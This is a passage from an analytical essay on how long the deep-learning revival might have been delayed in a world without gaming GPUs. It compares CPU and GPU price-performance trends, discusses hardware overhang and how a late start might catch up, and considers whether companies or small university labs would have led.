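| General speed test, 2006–2020 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 29 |
| Official price index, 2008–2013 | 8.3 | 11 | 28 | 51 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the delay, because ordinary programs gain little from wider arithmetic units. In the other four rows, a tenfold gap means a delay of four to eight years. The row for the three chips is the most reliable for neural networks. It gives almost the same delay as Moore's law for a tenfold gap, but a much longer one for a 70-fold gap. By 2013 these CPUs had closed a gap of about sevenfold, and any remaining gap would have had to close during the slower years that followed.

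GPUs improved steadily over the same period. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that researchers used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the difference could be due to chance. The formula leaves out this growth because its target for CPUs is a fixed card from the time of the revival, but the growth does affect what happens later. If speed per dollar doubles every 2.46 years for GPUs and every 4.7 years for CPUs, a tenfold gap grows to nearly fortyfold in a decade, so a world that stayed on CPUs would keep falling further behind ours.

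### What the formula leaves out

The formula wrongly assumes that money is a perfect substitute for speed. When each experiment depends on the last, extra machines help little unless the network divides well among them. So a laboratory with *s* at 4 and a gap of 10 would have waited between 2.6 and 6.6 years, and closer to 6.6 if Branwen is right that the field depended on long chains of failed experiments.

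Accepting longer training runs, by contrast, would have shortened the delay. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five to six days. If he had been willing to wait eleven, he could have used hardware half as fast, which CPUs would have reached *T* years earlier.

Competition from GPUs may also have caused some of the CPU's progress. Intel widened its arithmetic units in the same years that it was disputing claims about GPU speed-ups and developing Larrabee. If that competition caused one of the two doublings in FLOP per cycle, then CPUs would have been half as fast at this work in Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games. For the three desktop chips and a tenfold gap, the delay would rise from about six years to nearly twelve. That seems too pessimistic, because Intel had been adding such units to its PC chips since 1997, years before anyone used a GPU for science, and scientific customers,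 who bought mostly PC-type processors, wanted faster arithmetic. Intel's special instructions for neural networks don't affect the date of a revival, because they came much later, when the networks were already important.

The estimates of 28 and 51 years assume that everyone would have kept waiting for CPUs, however slowly they improved, instead of building special-purpose chips. But the more slowly CPUs improve, the fewer buyers a special-purpose chip needs to be worth developing, and Google alone was enough for the TPU. So a delay of much more than a decade is hard to believe, provided someone had already seen neural networks do something useful on CPUs.

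A chip designed for deep learning might also have been better than a gaming card. Computer Architecture Today argues that GPUs have a lasting handicap in their hardware for switching between thousands of threads, which games needed but matrix multiplication doesn't. Recent prices seem to support this. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e did about two and a half times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. That overstates the TPU's technical advantage, because Google pays what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit.

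### Published guesses

Few people have estimated the delay. The most direct attempt is a short blog essay, *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?* (artificial neural networks). It considers a world in which the mathematics of game graphics was so different that neural networks could not run on GPUs at all. This is a strict version of Case B, in which the cards exist but are useless for other work. The essay estimates the GPU's advantage at about ten times and argues that this is small enough that people would have used neural networks on CPUs anyway. That use would then have funded custom hardware, which would be "several years behind where it is right now".

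The essay's estimate of several years fits the table's four to eight years for a gap of ten. But the estimate assumes networks that already work on modern CPUs, and people learned how to build those networks largely on GPUs. It therefore leaves out the period before anyone knew how to build them, when most of the delay could have arisen.

Contributors to online forums about AI risk tend to expect less of a difference. Some assume that video games would have led to a suitable chip in any history close to ours, and that somebody would have tried large networks once the arithmetic was cheap. They were arguing about whether particular AI companies had sped things up, so they had no reason to imagine a world without games. Their assumption fairly reflects how unlikely Case A is, since people were paying to play video games long before 3D graphics, and it would take something strange to stop the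 market from growing. But it doesn't help us estimate how long the delay would be if the market had stopped growing.

One of these contributors makes a bolder guess that even if the revival had started ten years later, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) would arrive less than four years later than in our history. The guess assumes that a field that starts late can catch up.

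### Slower throughout, or a late start and a quick recovery?

If the revival had been delayed, AI might have followed the path it took in our world several years later, without ever catching up. Alternatively, neural networks might have started late but then advanced faster than they did in our world, because much of what they needed would already have existed.

People who study AI policy call the unused capacity in the second history a hardware overhang. They mostly discuss it in connection with a ban on large training runs. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can suddenly train much larger systems when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress follows only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can return to roughly where it would have been.

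Case A may meet the first condition, because a revival suddenly makes people willing to spend more. No law holds anyone back in this case, and CPUs get cheaper gradually. If the revival waits until CPUs match the gaming cards of 2012, researchers at that point have the same computing power per dollar as Krizhevsky had, with no surplus. But their spending can still jump. OpenAI estimated that the computation in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. On Epoch AI's trend, GPUs' speed per dollar grew only about fourfold over those five years. Nearly all the rest came from using more chips for longer, and from using them better. So in our own history, companies were already rushing to use hardware they could have bought earlier.

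A later revival would have had better chip manufacturing and more data to draw on. If it had come in 2018 instead of 2012, factories could have made far denser chips, and orders for phones, PCs and servers would have paid for most of that progress without games. A company that wanted a parallel chip could have had one made with the newest process. Assuming three years to design a chip that could train networks and to develop its software, the hardware in 2021 might have been close to what we actually had that year, though a first attempt would have had flaws that Nvidia, in our history, had fixed years before. Photographs, recorded speech and text would all have been more plentiful.

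Knowledge would have taken longer to recover. Between 2012 and 2021 thousands of people in our world learned how to train large networks, and many of them taught others. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growing computing budgets explain most of the progress in algorithms. If they are right, better machines would have let latecomers repeat nine years of discoveries in much less time. But people would still have had to think of the experiments, and universities can't train a generation of researchers in a year or two. A six-year delay in 2012 might have shrunk to three or four years by the mid-2020s. This is a guess, and it assumes that the company with the first good results published them.

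There is little historical evidence that delayed technologies catch up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for other technologies that had jumped forward after being held back, and concluded that there were no real examples. Land speed records came closest, but the jump did not last, and few people put much effort into them. Gwern Branwen describes neural networks as a case, because in his account hardware accumulated until the method was "doomed to success". The two views conflict unless deep learning is an exception, and it would be circular to use deep learning as evidence that it could have caught up.

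Cost also limits the speed of a recovery. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors don't put everything into larger machines at once, because the returns are uncertain and the costs are so high. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion. Cost matters much less near the start. Training AlexNet on rented servers in 2012 would have cost a few thousand dollars at most, and a company could have spent a thousand times that without asking its shareholders. So if deep learning had started late, it could probably have recovered quickly for the first few years, then more slowly as the costs grew.

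The second history therefore seems more likely than the first, at least for hardware. Hardware would have stayed permanently behind only if nobody had built accelerators even after neural networks had shown results, and in our world several companies built them even though they could buy GPUs.

### Who would have led?

In the formula, *s* depends on who is paying. Google devoted 1,000 machines to one experiment in 2012. Business Insider's *The weird way video games are paving the road to the future* repeats Nvidia's claim that 12 of its GPUs could do the work of the 2,000 CPUs in those machines, or about 170 CPUs per card. The true advantage was much smaller, because Google was using its CPUs inefficiently. But Google had them, so its *s* was bigger than any realistic *r*, and the formula gives no delay. A professor with a good grant might have been able to spend four times the price of the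 cards, which gives a delay of about two to seven years, depending on how well the work could be divided. A student with an ordinary budget would have waited the full four to eight years.

Without gaming cards, the first convincing result would probably have come from a company, and more likely in speech than in photographs. Nearly the opposite happened in our world, where Cireşan's group at a small Swiss institute and a graduate student in Toronto set the records in image recognition, each time with hardware worth a few hundred dollars, or a thousand at most.

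Companies would still have needed people who believed in deep learning. In 2010 most of them were in a few university laboratories, where Microsoft and Google found them. Students could have taken their ideas to internships, as some did, and tested them on company servers. This would have worked, but each idea would have needed a manager's approval, and Branwen argues that the ideas that eventually succeeded looked bad for years.

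The history of railroads suggests that small laboratories would have borne most of the loss. Leunig notes that the most valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons. One study of the period before the Civil War credited the great trunk lines with only 8% of the total saving, because canals already served the same routes. Google, like a city on a canal, had a workable alternative, while students and small institutes, like farms that had only wagons, did not.

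Convincing everybody else would also have taken longer, since few readers could have repeated an experiment that needed a company's cluster. For several years, a few companies might have known from their own experience that deep networks worked, while most university researchers had to take their word for it.
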